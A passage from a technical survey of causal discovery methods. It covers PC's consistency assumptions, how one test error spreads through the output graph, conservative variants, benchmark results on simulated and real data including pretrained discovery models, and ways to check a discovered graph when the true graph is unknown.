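These percentages depend on the uniform distribution of the coefficients, which is a convenient choice rather than an estimate from real systems. All the surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so a distribution with more weak effects, such as a normal one centred on zero, would give higher percentages, and one with mostly strong effects would give lower ones. Uhler and colleagues also repeated the simulations with a minimum coefficient size of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. This greatly reduced the violations for trees and reduced them less for rings. It made almost no difference for graphs with many mediators, where strong effects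 can also nearly cancel. Knowing that all the direct effects are large therefore gives an auditor little reassurance if the graph has many paths.

The share of violations also differs from PC's error rate, because PC does not run all 11,520 tests, and a correlation below λ matters only if PC tests it and gets the wrong result. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only partial correlations between variables that share an edge, with conditioning sets of limited size. The violations fell only slightly. Uhler and colleagues conclude that PC is unlikely to be consistent when there are many variables relative to the number of records. Even for trees, the number of variables has to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records. A few thousand records would therefore be far too few for the thousands of variables that PC can handle in a sparse graph.

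A method that searches for the best penalised likelihood can be consistent without strong faithfulness, but it needs a different condition on the size of the coefficients, and Uhler and colleagues could not say how the two conditions compare in general. Knowing the order of the variables has a clearer benefit. If we know that A comes before B and B before C, and there are no hidden common causes, we only need ordinary regression to check whether each possible arrow has a coefficient of zero, and near-cancellation between paths no longer matters.

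### Why flexible tests do not remove the problem

So far we have assumed normal data and linear effects, for which a good test exists. Without such assumptions, even a single test is a problem, because Shah and Peters proved that no useful test of conditional independence can control its false alarm rate for every continuous distribution.

We can see roughly why by hiding information in a variable's decimal places. Suppose X affects Y, Z is a continuous variable unrelated to both, and we replace Z's digits from the twentieth decimal place onwards with a code for the value of X. Anyone who knows Z exactly now knows X, so X and Y are now independent given Z. But the altered data match the original data to nineteen decimal places, so a test that raises false alarms in at most 5% of samples from the altered system will also detect the dependence in at most about 5% of samples from the original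 one. An analyst could design a test that reads the twentieth digit, but there are infinitely many other codes, and the 5% limit on false alarms has to hold for all of them.

Real data rarely contain codes like this, and assumptions that rule them out make useful tests possible again. One such assumption is that the distributions of X and Y change only gradually with Z, so the twentieth digit cannot matter. Another is that a regression can estimate the averages of X and Y given Z accurately enough from the available sample. The strongest common assumption, linear effects with normal noise, allows the use of Fisher's z test. Averin and colleagues note that a test built on a correct assumption like these is typically more powerful than a flexible one.

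The assumption may be false. Averin and colleagues cite work showing that if the size of the noise varies even mildly between cases, classical tests can lose much of their power and PC can return more false edges. Household spending, the earlier example, has this kind of noise because it varies more among the rich. A larger sample doesn't correct a false assumption about the noise.

### How one error spreads

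PC reuses each test result when it orients edges, so an error can affect parts of the graph far from where it occurred. In *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models*, Faller and Janzing (2025) point out that a single wrong test can cause arbitrarily large changes to the graph.

Suppose parents' schooling affects a person's schooling, schooling affects income, and income affects both rent and savings. This graph has no colliders, so the correct CPDAG has four edges and no arrowheads. Suppose also that PC misses the weak correlation between rent and savings but gets every other test right. It stores the empty set as that pair's separating set and draws rent → income ← savings. Meek's first rule then gives income → schooling, and then schooling → parents' schooling. The one missed correlation makes all four arrows point backwards, including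 one that is two steps away from the error.

Most readers would notice that a person's income can't affect their parents' schooling. With less familiar variables, they would have to rely on the algorithm to show that something was wrong, and it sometimes does. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a row of variables in which PC has found two colliders some distance apart. The first collider requires the edges between them to point right, and the second requires them to point left. No DAG has exactly these colliders, so at least one test is wrong or one of PC's assumptions is false.

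Some versions of PC mark the edges between the two colliders as conflicting. But PC may also have oriented edges on the far side of the first collider, where no conflict occurs. If PC identified the first collider incorrectly, those unmarked arrows are unreliable too. A conflict anywhere in the output is therefore a reason to doubt unmarked edges as well as marked ones.

Often there is no conflict. The wrong output for the chain, A → B ← C, agrees with every test that PC ran. Faltenbacher and colleagues give a similar chain as an example of an error that nobody could detect from PC's tests and output alone. Their coherency scores, which compare the tests with the output, would be perfect.

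False alarms cause different errors. In the example with X, Y, Z and W, suppose the test wrongly finds a dependence between X and Y, and PC keeps the edge between them. X, Y and Z are then all linked, so PC no longer identifies Z as a collider and leaves every edge without an arrowhead. The output has gained a false edge and lost three correct arrows, but none of its edges points the wrong way.

### Conservative PC

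Joseph Ramsey, Peter Spirtes and Jiji Zhang introduced conservative PC in 2006 to avoid orienting edges based on a single test. For each triple A – B – C in which no edge joins A and C, the algorithm tests whether A and C are independent given each subset of A's neighbours and each subset of C's neighbours. It marks B as a collider if B is in none of the sets that make A and C independent, and as a non-collider if B is in all of them. If B is in only some of them, the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous and does not use it to orient other edges.

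In the chain with 200 records, PC stops after finding A and C independent without conditioning. Conservative PC also tests them given B. Their true partial correlation is zero, so this test will nearly always find independence too. B is then in one separating set but not the other, so the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous and does not reverse B → C.

However, conservative PC also withholds correct arrows. Suppose the true graph is a collider, A → B ← C, where B again has a correlation of 0.3 with each of the other two variables. Given B, the partial correlation between A and C is about −0.10, and with 200 records the test misses it about seven times in ten. Conservative PC then finds A and C independent both with and without B, and marks the triple as ambiguous. PC would have drawn both arrows correctly, but it also draws this collider for most samples from the chain, so its result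 is weak evidence that the true graph is a collider.

Conservative PC deletes edges by the same method as PC, and that method can leave a false edge in the graph. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that we can translate into an audit. Membership in a protected group affects a record, and both affect two scores. Developers have adjusted the scores so that neither is correlated with group, so PC and conservative PC delete the edges from group to the scores. The scores are independent given both group and record, but neither algorithm conditions on group when testing them, because group is no longer a neighbour of either score. Both algorithms therefore return a false edge between the scores.

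Running more tests on the same records also helps less than collecting more records. In an example from Faller and Janzing, X and Y are related and Z is unrelated to both, but Y and Z happen to be correlated in the sample. PC later tests Y and Z again, given X. Since X is unrelated to Z, conditioning on it hardly changes the correlation, so the second test is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. In Faller and Janzing's simulations of normal data, when earlier results and the laws of probability already implied a test's result, the test mostly gave that result. An analyst who counts such agreements as separate evidence will be overconfident.

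### Weaker assumptions with an "undecided" answer

Strong faithfulness is a demanding assumption because it excludes every weak arrow. Zhang and Spirtes also considered a milder condition, the k-Constraint, which allows weak arrows. It requires every partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times as large as the direct effect between them, for some fixed k, so a small partial correlation implies a small direct effect. They suggest that social scientists implicitly assume something similar when they drop insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the remaining coefficients causally.

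This condition is not enough to make PC uniformly consistent, because it still allows the weak first link in A → B → C. It is enough if the algorithm can also return "no conclusion". For the graph with X, Y, Z and W, Zhang and Spirtes' modified algorithm draws no conclusion about the effect of Z on W if the correlation of either X or Y with Z is too weak to pass a threshold.

Spirtes and Zhang later weakened the assumption further, to k-triangle-faithfulness, which applies only to triangles of linked variables. For two variables in a triangle, the partial correlation must be at least k times their direct effect whenever the conditioning set leaves the path through the third variable open, because the direct and indirect effects could then nearly cancel. Under this assumption, the algorithm can draw uniformly consistent conclusions about some features of the graph but must return "undecidable"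 for others.

An auditor still can't check the value of k from the data. In the earlier example of a score adjusted for demographic parity, group had a direct effect of −0.3 on the score and a correlation of zero with it, which violates the assumption for every positive k. If the adjustment left a correlation of 0.02, the assumption would hold only for k below about 0.07, and a smaller k requires a larger sample. Even this weaker assumption is therefore doubtful where a developer may have tuned a model to equalise outcomes.

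### Limiting false discoveries

The m-conservative PC algorithm of Jahn and colleagues has an error bound for finite samples. It is designed only to limit false positive claims, not to recover the whole equivalence class.

The algorithm begins with an undirected graph that links two variables if they are dependent given all the others. For each pair of variables, it then tests every conditioning set drawn from the variables within m steps of one of the two in this graph. It runs all of these tests before deleting any edges, so an early mistake can't prevent a later test. In the example with two adjusted scores, it conditions on both group and record and correctly removes the edge between the scores. It keeps an edge only if every test for that pair finds a dependence, using a cutoff adjusted for the number of pairs. It then orients colliders as conservative PC does, but marks additional triples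 as ambiguous if the test results contradict one another.

If each variable has at most Δ neighbours in the true graph, the bound is

$$\text{expected false discovery rate} \le (\Delta + 1)\,\alpha + p$$

where p is the probability that the undirected graph lacks an edge it should have. The false discovery rate is the share of edges that one would have to delete from the output before it no longer claimed any dependence that the true graph lacks. A collider drawn in the wrong place therefore counts as an error, as well as an edge that should not exist. With at most three neighbours, α = 0.01 and p = 0.01, the bound is 5%.

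The algorithm requires only a very weak form of faithfulness. The undirected graph can omit the link between two directly linked variables only if the direct effect of one on the other exactly cancels the dependence created by conditioning on their common effects. The algorithm requires that this never happen when m = 1, but it tolerates small connected groups of such failures when m is larger. If m is large enough, the algorithm runs every possible test and needs no faithfulness assumption. Running every test takes 11,520 tests for ten variables and about 50 million for twenty.

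The bound still depends on the sample size through p. With few records, the first step may well miss a weak dependence, and the bound is then not very informative. The proof also assumes linear effects, normally distributed noise and no hidden common causes.

The running time grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous triples. Jahn and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 records, with a five-minute limit per run. Five of ten runs finished for 20 variables with an average of three neighbours each, and none finished for 25 variables with five neighbours each.

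The output can also be hard to use, because it often contains many ambiguous triples and so represents many different DAGs. The bound applies to whichever of these DAGs has the fewest false discoveries, and the auditor doesn't know which one that is. If the auditor picks one to compute an effect, the bound may not hold for it.

For an audit, the most serious limitation is that the bound does not cover missing edges, so even an empty graph satisfies it, with a false discovery rate of zero. The correction for many tests also makes missing edges more likely. With ten variables, α = 0.05 and 15 edges in the output, the algorithm keeps an edge only if every test for it gives a p-value below about 0.004. With 200 records, a single test at that cutoff misses a correlation of 0.2 about half the time, compared with about one time in five at the usual 5% level. If the missing edge is the one from a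 protected group to a decision, the auditor may wrongly report that there is no direct discrimination.

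## How accurate are the algorithms where the true graph is known?

On real data, most of the arrows that current algorithms draw are missing from the accepted graph, and some algorithms score no better than a method that orders the variables at random. Scores on simulated data are much higher, partly because of quirks in the simulations.

### Scoring a graph

A benchmark compares the graph an algorithm returns with the true graph, usually edge by edge. Precision is the share of the returned arrows that are in the true graph, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the algorithm returned. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to turn the returned graph into the true one, so lower is better.

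In the earlier example with schooling, income, rent and savings, one missed correlation led PC to reverse all four arrows. Its precision and recall are both 0, and its SHD is 4. If we ignore direction, though, its graph matches the true graph exactly. A graph with no edges would also have an SHD of 4, so an algorithm can get a respectable SHD by drawing few edges.

The structural intervention distance (SID) is closer to what an auditor needs. It counts the pairs of variables for which the returned graph would give a wrong prediction of how setting one affects the other.

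Scores for directed edges can understate the accuracy of PC, which leaves some edges undirected by design. On the 14 benchmarks that Blöbaum and colleagues used to test their pretrained model FoundCause, PC's average F1 was 0.45 for directed edges and 0.66 when direction was ignored.

### Simulated graphs and the variance clue

Most benchmarks are simulations. A program draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random strength, adds noise and generates as many rows of data as the researcher wants. The researcher therefore knows the true graph, but the program's default settings may reveal it in ways that real data would not.

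NOTEARS, an algorithm from 2018, did remarkably well on such data. It fits the equations of all the variables at once, minimising the total squared error under a constraint that forbids loops. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of its success to the variables' variances. Their argument begins with two variables, where A causes B:

$$A = N_A, \qquad B = wA + N_B$$

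The noise terms are independent, so the variances are

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}(N_A), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(B) = w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_A) + \mathrm{Var}(N_B)$$

B gets variance from A and adds noise of its own, so its variance is larger than A's whenever $(1 - w^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(N_A) < \mathrm{Var}(N_B)$. This holds for any w above 1 or below −1, and for every non-zero w if the two noise terms have equal variance.

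The total squared error of a graph is the variance of the variable without a parent plus the variance that remains in the other after regression. If r is the correlation between A and B, the errors of the two possible graphs differ by

$$\left[\mathrm{Var}(A) + (1-r^2)\mathrm{Var}(B)\right] - \left[\mathrm{Var}(B) + (1-r^2)\mathrm{Var}(A)\right] = r^2\left[\mathrm{Var}(A) - \mathrm{Var}(B)\right]$$

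The graph A → B has a smaller squared error than B → A exactly when A has the smaller variance, so minimising squared error means drawing the arrow from the variable with less variance to the one with more.

Changing the units can reverse this arrow. If w and both noise variances are 1, the error is 2 for A → B and 2.5 for B → A. Recording A in units half as large doubles its values and raises its variance to 4. The errors become 5 for A → B and 4 for B → A, so the method now picks the wrong direction. An auditor could get a different graph by recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

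Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. If it is 1, sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and if it is 0.5, the variances contain no information about that order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, where they drew the arrow strengths between 0.5 and 2, positive or negative, as many papers do. Two-thirds of these strengths exceed 1 in size, and variance tends to accumulate along a path.

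To see how much of the benchmark performance this explains, they wrote a deliberately simple method, sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, runs a sparse regression of each one on those before it, and keeps the arrows the regression selects. On the usual simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, another leading method of the same type. When they standardised the data to give every variable the same variance, NOTEARS performed far worse, and neither it nor GOLEM could recover the true graph or even its Markov equivalence class. PC and DirectLiNGAM do not use the variables' scale, so standardising should not affect them.

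Simulations with nonlinear effects had the same weakness. In one set of sparse graphs, drawing an arrow from every lower-variance variable to every higher-variance one gave an average SID of 7.7, compared with 27.9 for a random order. But on a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57, so variance would give a method that relies on it little information.

### Repairing the simulations

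Standardising the data after simulation removes the differences in variance but does not change the correlations, which also follow a pattern. In a chain of four variables where every arrow has strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. The correlations rise along the chain because noise makes up a shrinking share of each variable's variance. Someone who knows how the simulation works can therefore guess the chain's direction, even though the forward and backward chains are Markov equivalent. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule of this kind beats chance on standardised data.

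A related measure, R²-sortability, measures whether later variables in the causal order are easier to predict from all the others. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes standardising each variable during the simulation, before it affects the next one. In the four-variable chain, this would make all three correlations 0.71 and remove the clue. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) presents another generator, DaO, and reports that its data are less R²-sortable than data from two older generators.

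These repairs can introduce the opposite pattern. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) found that standardising during the simulation removes varsortability, but that in denser graphs the variables later in the causal order tend to be harder to predict. It also found that DaO's data are strongly varsortable in reverse, with variance falling along the causal order. A method could score well on such data by sorting the variables from highest to lowest variance. Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting varsortability and including a sorting baseline for every benchmark, which would expose patterns in either direction.

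*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the simulations more realistic in another way. Besides 1,000 random systems, it includes 100 simulations of processes in fields such as lending and healthcare, and 100 built around scientific formulas. In one simulation, wildfire smoke raises the reading of an official air monitor, a high reading can trigger an alert, and the alert leads people to spend less time outdoors. The graph has 20 variables and 26 arrows, each with a written justification. When an algorithm gets such a graph wrong, the error is easy to interpret. For example, the algorithm may have confused a cheap sensor's reading with the actual air quality. However, the researchers still had to choose the equations and the noise, and they used language models for part of the work.

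### Real systems with known structure

The best-known real benchmark is a 2005 dataset by Karen Sachs and colleagues, who measured 11 proteins and other signalling molecules in individual human immune cells. The graph used as the true one is based largely on earlier biological research. Li and colleagues caution that nobody has independently verified that the published graphs for the real datasets they use, including this one, are the unique true graphs.

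Eighteen methods were run on the protein data after the rows with interventions were removed. PC had an F1 of 0.32, LiNGAM 0.30 and NOTEARS 0.34, compared with 0.28 for a control that orders the variables randomly and then runs regressions. LiNGAM returned only seven arrows, four of which were right. The accepted graph has 20 arrows in this version, so a graph with no edges would have an SHD of 20, which is better than PC's 24 and only slightly worse than the 18 of LiNGAM and NOTEARS.

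In 2025, Gideon Stein and colleagues released CausalRivers, a benchmark of measurements from connected rivers. The true graph is known from geography, because water upstream affects water downstream and not the reverse. This makes it much more certain than the protein graph. Recovering it from the measurements is still not trivial, since rain over a whole region can make unconnected rivers rise together.

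CausalBench, by Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues, uses gene perturbation experiments, which intervene on chosen genes by altering their activity and record how other genes in the same cells respond. A response shows that one gene affects another, but the effect may pass through a third gene, so the response does not establish a direct arrow. Results in this field also depend on the choice of score. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* that simple baselines matched deep neural networks at predicting cells' responses until other researchers recalibrated the metrics.

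The Causal Chambers are laboratory devices that Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann built to test causal discovery algorithms. One is a light tunnel with a controllable light source, two rotating polarising filters and sensors. According to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), it has 41 variables, and an experimenter can intervene on 32. The causal graph for its standard configuration has 38 variables and 57 arrows, and follows from the physics of the device. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) notes that, unlike a typical simulator, the tunnel has sensors that add their own noise.

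Researchers can also use the tunnel to test what happens when an important variable is missing. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reports a test in which methods had to identify the variable behind a disturbance. RCG scored 100% when that variable was in the data. Hiding the variable made it an unmeasured common cause of the variables it affects, and RCG's score fell by 50 points. The paper's new method lost about two points.

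Jonnalagedda and colleagues point out that most real benchmarks with known structure have continuous variables, frequent measurements and stable mechanisms. Good results on rivers or a light tunnel may therefore not carry over to business or medical records, where important events are rare and people change their behaviour.

### Models trained on simulated graphs

FoundCause is one of several pretrained discovery networks that take a new dataset and return a probability for each possible arrow in a single pass. *CDFM* (2026), which introduces another, presents this as an alternative to choosing an algorithm and checking its assumptions for each dataset. These networks still rely on assumptions, because the training simulations determine which patterns they treat as signs of causation.

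Li and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with older methods. The table shows average F1 scores for some of them on data without interventions. GIES is a version of GES that can also use data from interventions. The last row is the random-order control.

| Method | Type | Random simulations | Simulated processes | Simulated formulas | 13 real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | pretrained | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
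| TabCausal | pretrained | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | pretrained | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Arrow | pretrained | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| AVICI | pretrained | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES | score-based | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| PC | constraint-based | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| NOTEARS | squared error | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| LiNGAM | non-normal noise | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
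| Random order | control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

FoundCause scores highest in all three simulated columns but does only about as well as the random control on real data. On two records of traffic through a web application, only 11% and 8% of its arrows were right. CDFM does best on the real datasets, but on average only a third of its arrows there are right.

PC's F1 on real data is slightly below the random control's. The control draws many more arrows, which raises its recall, but its average SHD is about twice as high (59.8 against 28.8), so the lower F1 doesn't make PC worse than random. The averages on real data are also imprecise because some of the 13 datasets have only four variables and three arrows, and a single arrow can change the score a lot. TabCausal scores 0.86 on one of these small datasets and 0 on another.

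Blöbaum and colleagues report a much better average F1 for FoundCause, 0.531, on their 14 benchmarks. Several of these use data that a program generates from standard networks, which makes them closer to the training simulations than most of Li and colleagues' real datasets are. Even on these 14 benchmarks, FoundCause had only a small lead over GRaSP, an older type of method that searches over orderings of the variables. GRaSP averaged 0.516, and each method scored best on three datasets.

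Models may score highly on simulated data because the test systems resemble the ones they were trained on. Li and colleagues checked this by listing the types of graph, mechanism and noise that each model's developers had documented using in training. FoundCause's training covered about half of the types in the benchmark. On the other half, its F1 was about 60% above the average of four graph-search methods, including PC and GIES, and this lead was no smaller than on the types covered in training. On types outside their own training, TabCausal was 22% above the same average, while Arrow and AVICI were 17% and 25% below it.

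FoundCause's lead on simulations is therefore not due only to familiarity with particular types of simulation. But the unfamiliar types were also simulated, by the same benchmark program. Many tests by developers have the same limitation. *DAG-FM* (2026) reports that its model beat other pretrained models on graphs, mechanisms and noise left out of training, and *Arrow* (2026) includes similar tests. The survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence that CSIvA, an early pretrained model, generalised poorly to unfamiliar causal structures, and that more varied training helped.

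Pretrained models can avoid the variance clue more easily. FoundCause standardises its input, and all but one of the 45 statistics it computes for each pair of variables are essentially independent of scale. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained the model without these statistics, which include correlations and measures of asymmetry, its F1 fell from 0.531 to 0.169. But standardising does not remove patterns in the correlations, so a network could still learn the ones that its training simulations happen to produce.

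Some pretrained models also get worse with more data. In Li and colleagues' simulations with 30 variables, CauScale's F1 peaked at 0.41 with one or two thousand rows and fell to 0.35 with 10,000. Arrow's fell from 0.36 to 0.33. When PC's assumptions hold, its consistency theorem rules out a lasting decline like this, but pretrained networks have no such guarantee.

### Company records with expert labels

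CauFin, a benchmark by Jonnalagedda and colleagues, is closer to the records an auditor might have. It follows 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters, from 2018 to 2025. It records 71 types of company action, such as taking on debt or replacing a director, and 11 financial statement items, such as revenue and equity. The task is to find which actions directly affect which items within the next four quarters.

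Three annotators judged each of the 781 possible pairs using a written rubric, without seeing the data. In the final labels, 222 pairs are direct, 429 are not direct, and 130 are uncertain. The scores cover only the 651 pairs labelled direct or not direct.

The main score is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen direct pair above a randomly chosen pair that is not direct. If an action directly affects two items but not three others, there are six comparisons, and a method that gets five right has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Jonnalagedda and colleagues compare only pairs with the same action, because any method has more evidence about a frequent action than a rare one.

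The comparison covered seven discovery methods and two simple baselines. PCMCI+ is a version of PC for time series, and DYNOTEARS and NTS-NOTEARS are versions of NOTEARS. The two Granger methods test whether one variable's past helps to predict another. Of the baselines, cross-correlation measures how strongly an action correlates with later values of an item, and the event average measures the mean change after an action.

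| Method | AUROC within action | Gain over shifted dates | AUROC within item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| LiNGAM for repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Event average | 0.646 | 0.111 | 0.571 |
| Linear Granger test | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| Neural Granger model | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
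| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

No discovery method matches plain cross-correlation, even though Jonnalagedda and colleagues used the labels to choose each method's best settings. PCMCI+ was too slow to tune fully, so an unrestricted version might do better. The table omits the seventh method, SVAR-RFCI, a version of RFCI for time series. It was also too slow to tune fully, and it drew no arrow from action to item for any of the direct pairs.

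The scores in the first column are partly misleading because some items are direct targets of many actions and others of almost none. Ranking each pair by how often other actions directly target its item, without any company data, gives an AUROC of 0.860. The other two columns correct for this. For the second column, Jonnalagedda and colleagues moved each company's actions by at least five quarters and reran the methods. LiNGAM still scored 0.643 with the wrong dates, so most of its apparent success did not depend on when the actions happened. The last column compares different actions on the same item, and cross-correlation is still ahead, but its 90% interval overlaps with that of the linear Granger test.

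Discovery is hard on this data partly because most actions are rare. The median action occurs in 0.7% of company-quarters. Jonnalagedda and colleagues planted artificial effects in the data and found that a simple test needs about 752 occurrences to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation 80% of the time. Forty of the 71 actions fall short of that number, and they account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. Actions also tend to coincide, which makes their effects hard to separate. For the median action, 89% of occurrences fall in a quarter when the same company took another recorded action.

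Extreme values are another problem. Even after Jonnalagedda and colleagues capped the largest and smallest 1% of values, the top 1% of rows contributed between 27% and 76% of each item's sum of squares, so a few hundred rows can dominate a regression on nearly 90,000.

Revenue and the four balance-sheet items also change slowly from quarter to quarter, so 31 quarters from one company contain much less information than 31 independent observations. For the slowest-changing item, the 89,931 company-quarters contain only about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. Slow drift can also make an item look related to an action that merely happened while the item was rising or falling.

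Choosing the right variables to condition on is central to any discovery method, so Jonnalagedda and colleagues tried taking them from the expert graph. If the graph were correct and complete, and the usual assumptions held, conditioning on an item's other direct causes should remove its association with any action that is not a direct cause. They tested this on items that measure flows, such as income. The AUROC within action fell from 0.647 to 0.533 on the unscaled data. Depending on how they prepared the data, 64% to 83% of the detected associations that should have vanished remained. Hidden common causes, arrows missing from the expert graph, or a test that fits the data poorly could explain this.

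The expert labels record whether an accounting mechanism plausibly exists, and nobody verified the effects by experiment. A direct effect may be real but too small to matter. All three annotators agreed on 347 of the 429 pairs labelled not direct, but on only 95 of the 222 labelled direct. Mistakes in the labels probably don't fully explain the methods' errors, since a simple before-and-after test scored about the same on the unanimous pairs (0.647) as on all pairs (0.658). But where a method disagrees with a contested label, the benchmark can't show which is wrong.

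## How can a discovered graph be checked when the true graph is unknown?

An analyst without the true graph can still look for contradictions. A discovered graph may conflict with the test results that produced it, with the results of tests the algorithm never ran, or with the graph the same algorithm returns when run on fewer of the variables. A contradiction means that some assumption is false or some test result is wrong. Finding no contradictions is much weaker evidence that the graph is right, because many wrong graphs are also consistent with the data.

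### Comparing the graph with its own tests

PC can return a graph that contradicts its own test results. In an example adapted from Faltenbacher and colleagues, group affects income, income affects a credit record, and a model's score depends on both the record and group:

$$\text{income} = \text{group} + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \text{record} = \text{income} + \varepsilon_2, \qquad \text{score} = 2\,\text{record} - 2\,\text{group} + \varepsilon_3$$

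Group raises the score by 2 through the record and lowers it by 2 directly, so group and score are independent. PC deletes the edge between them, then deletes two more edges and returns group – income – record – score, with no arrowheads and no marked conflicts. An open path connects group to score, so the graph implies that they are dependent, but PC's test found them independent.

The coherency score counts such mismatches. In its simplest form, it is

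$$1 - \frac{\text{tests whose result disagrees with the graph}}{\text{tests the algorithm ran}}$$

In simulations of this example, the score averaged about 0.88 with both 100 and 10,000 records. If chance errors in the tests were the only problem, the score would approach 1 as the data grew. Faltenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest computing it on larger and larger portions of a dataset. A score that stays low is evidence of a false assumption, though a score that rises slowly can look much the same.

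A score below 1 can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in the graph. On a widely used dataset of 392 cars, PC's default version returns a graph with no conflicts, but about 8% of the test results contradict it. Fuel economy and engine displacement are independent given weight and any one of acceleration, horsepower or number of cylinders. Only one of these three separating sets contains horsepower, and PC's arrows depend on which set it happens to store.

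Faltenbacher and colleagues proved that this comparison finds every error that can be detected from the algorithm's tests and output. If the graph has no marked conflicts and the score is 1, some distribution matches all the test results and is faithful to the graph. The comparison can still miss serious errors. For example, if income were missing from the data, PC would return group → record ← score, which fits every test. The comparison can also miss hidden common causes if they link every pair of variables, because PC's graph then implies no independence that a test could contradict.

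A high score is therefore weak evidence that a graph is right. On the protein data, PC scored 0.98 after the software resolved the orientation conflicts in PC's output, although PC's graphs for these proteins have matched the accepted one poorly. In simulations of 10,400 random graphs, graphs with lower scores had larger errors on average. But every effect in those simulations was between 0.8 and 1.2, so they didn't include the weak effects that cause many undetectable errors.

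### Tests the algorithm did not run

The PC algorithm skips most of the possible independence tests, so an analyst might run the skipped tests to check the graph, much as one tests a prediction model on held-out data. Faller and Janzing show that only some of the skipped tests are useful as checks.

Suppose PC has found that X and Z are independent and that each is dependent on Y, so it draws X → Y ← Z. The graph implies that X and Y are dependent given Z, but this already follows from PC's findings, so a test that confirms it adds no support for the graph. If X were independent of Z, and also independent of Y given Z, the laws of probability would make X independent of Y, which contradicts the dependence PC found.

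Assuming faithfulness, the graph also implies that X and Z are dependent given Y, and here the laws of probability allow either result. For example, Y might be a two-digit code whose first digit depends only on X and whose second depends only on Z. X and Z would then be independent given Y, although PC's earlier results would be the same. Passing this test is therefore evidence for the graph, because the test could have failed. If it does fail, the analyst still has to work out why, since the arrows may be correct and only faithfulness false, as with the two-digit code.

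The same test would usually detect the false collider that PC tends to draw for a chain with weak links. Conservative PC already runs this test, but Faller and Janzing's approach also covers variables further apart in the graph.

Counting the tests that agree with a graph can favor a false graph over the true one. In the earlier example, Y is related to X and happens to be correlated with an unrelated Z, so the tests are likely to find Y and Z dependent both with and without conditioning on X. If the other four possible tests come out right, five of the six results fit the false graph X → Y → Z and only four fit the true one.

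Faller and Janzing found a similar effect when they learned graphs from the protein data. The graphs failed a larger share of tests when tests whose results were already implied were left out. None of the graphs matched the accepted one, so including the implied tests would have made them look better than they were.

More tests, even accurate ones, cannot always correct an error. Suppose the true graph links every pair of variables, but one test wrongly finds two of them independent given all the others. A graph without the edge between those two then fits every test result. If that edge ran from group to a decision, an auditor would find no reason in the results to restore it.

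### Leaving variables out

Another check is to run the algorithm on different subsets of the variables and see whether a single causal model could account for all the resulting graphs (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Compatibility*).

Take the earlier example in which group affects a score directly and through a record, and the two effects cancel. Add the loan amount, which also affects the score but is unrelated to group and record. PC gives these results:

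| Variables in the data | PC's graph |
|---|---|
| group, record, score | group → record ← score |
| record, score, amount | record → score ← amount |

The arrow between record and score has reversed. The first graph implies that changing the record would leave the score unchanged, and the second implies that it would change the score, so at least one graph is wrong. Splitting the data by rows, as in ordinary cross-validation, would not reveal the problem, because group and score are uncorrelated in any large random sample of rows. PC would run into the same conflict if it had all four variables, but versions of PC that let one arrow overwrite another would not show it.

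FCI would pass this check and still be wrong. It returns group o→ record ←o score for the first subset and record o→ score ←o amount for the second. These graphs are compatible if record and score share a hidden common cause and neither affects the other, but the record does affect the score. Faller and colleagues proved that FCI can return incompatible graphs for other distributions.

The degree of contradiction can be measured as the share of variable pairs for which different subsets imply different causal effects, counting only pairs for which the algorithm gives a definite answer. In a test on 100 simulated datasets with RCD, a relative of LiNGAM that allows hidden common causes, contradictions were common even though the data met RCD's assumptions. Datasets with more contradictions also tended to have worse graphs, with a correlation of 0.52 after allowing for the density of the true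 graph. When the score was used to choose between two settings of RCD, it selected the better one in 68% of datasets and the worse one in 28%.

The score is somewhat informative about accuracy, at least in simulations, but an algorithm can be perfectly consistent without learning anything about causes. Faller and colleagues describe one that orders variables by entropy, draws every arrow in that order and adds a hidden common cause for every pair, so its graphs never contradict one another. Sorting variables by variance would also give the same directions on every subset.

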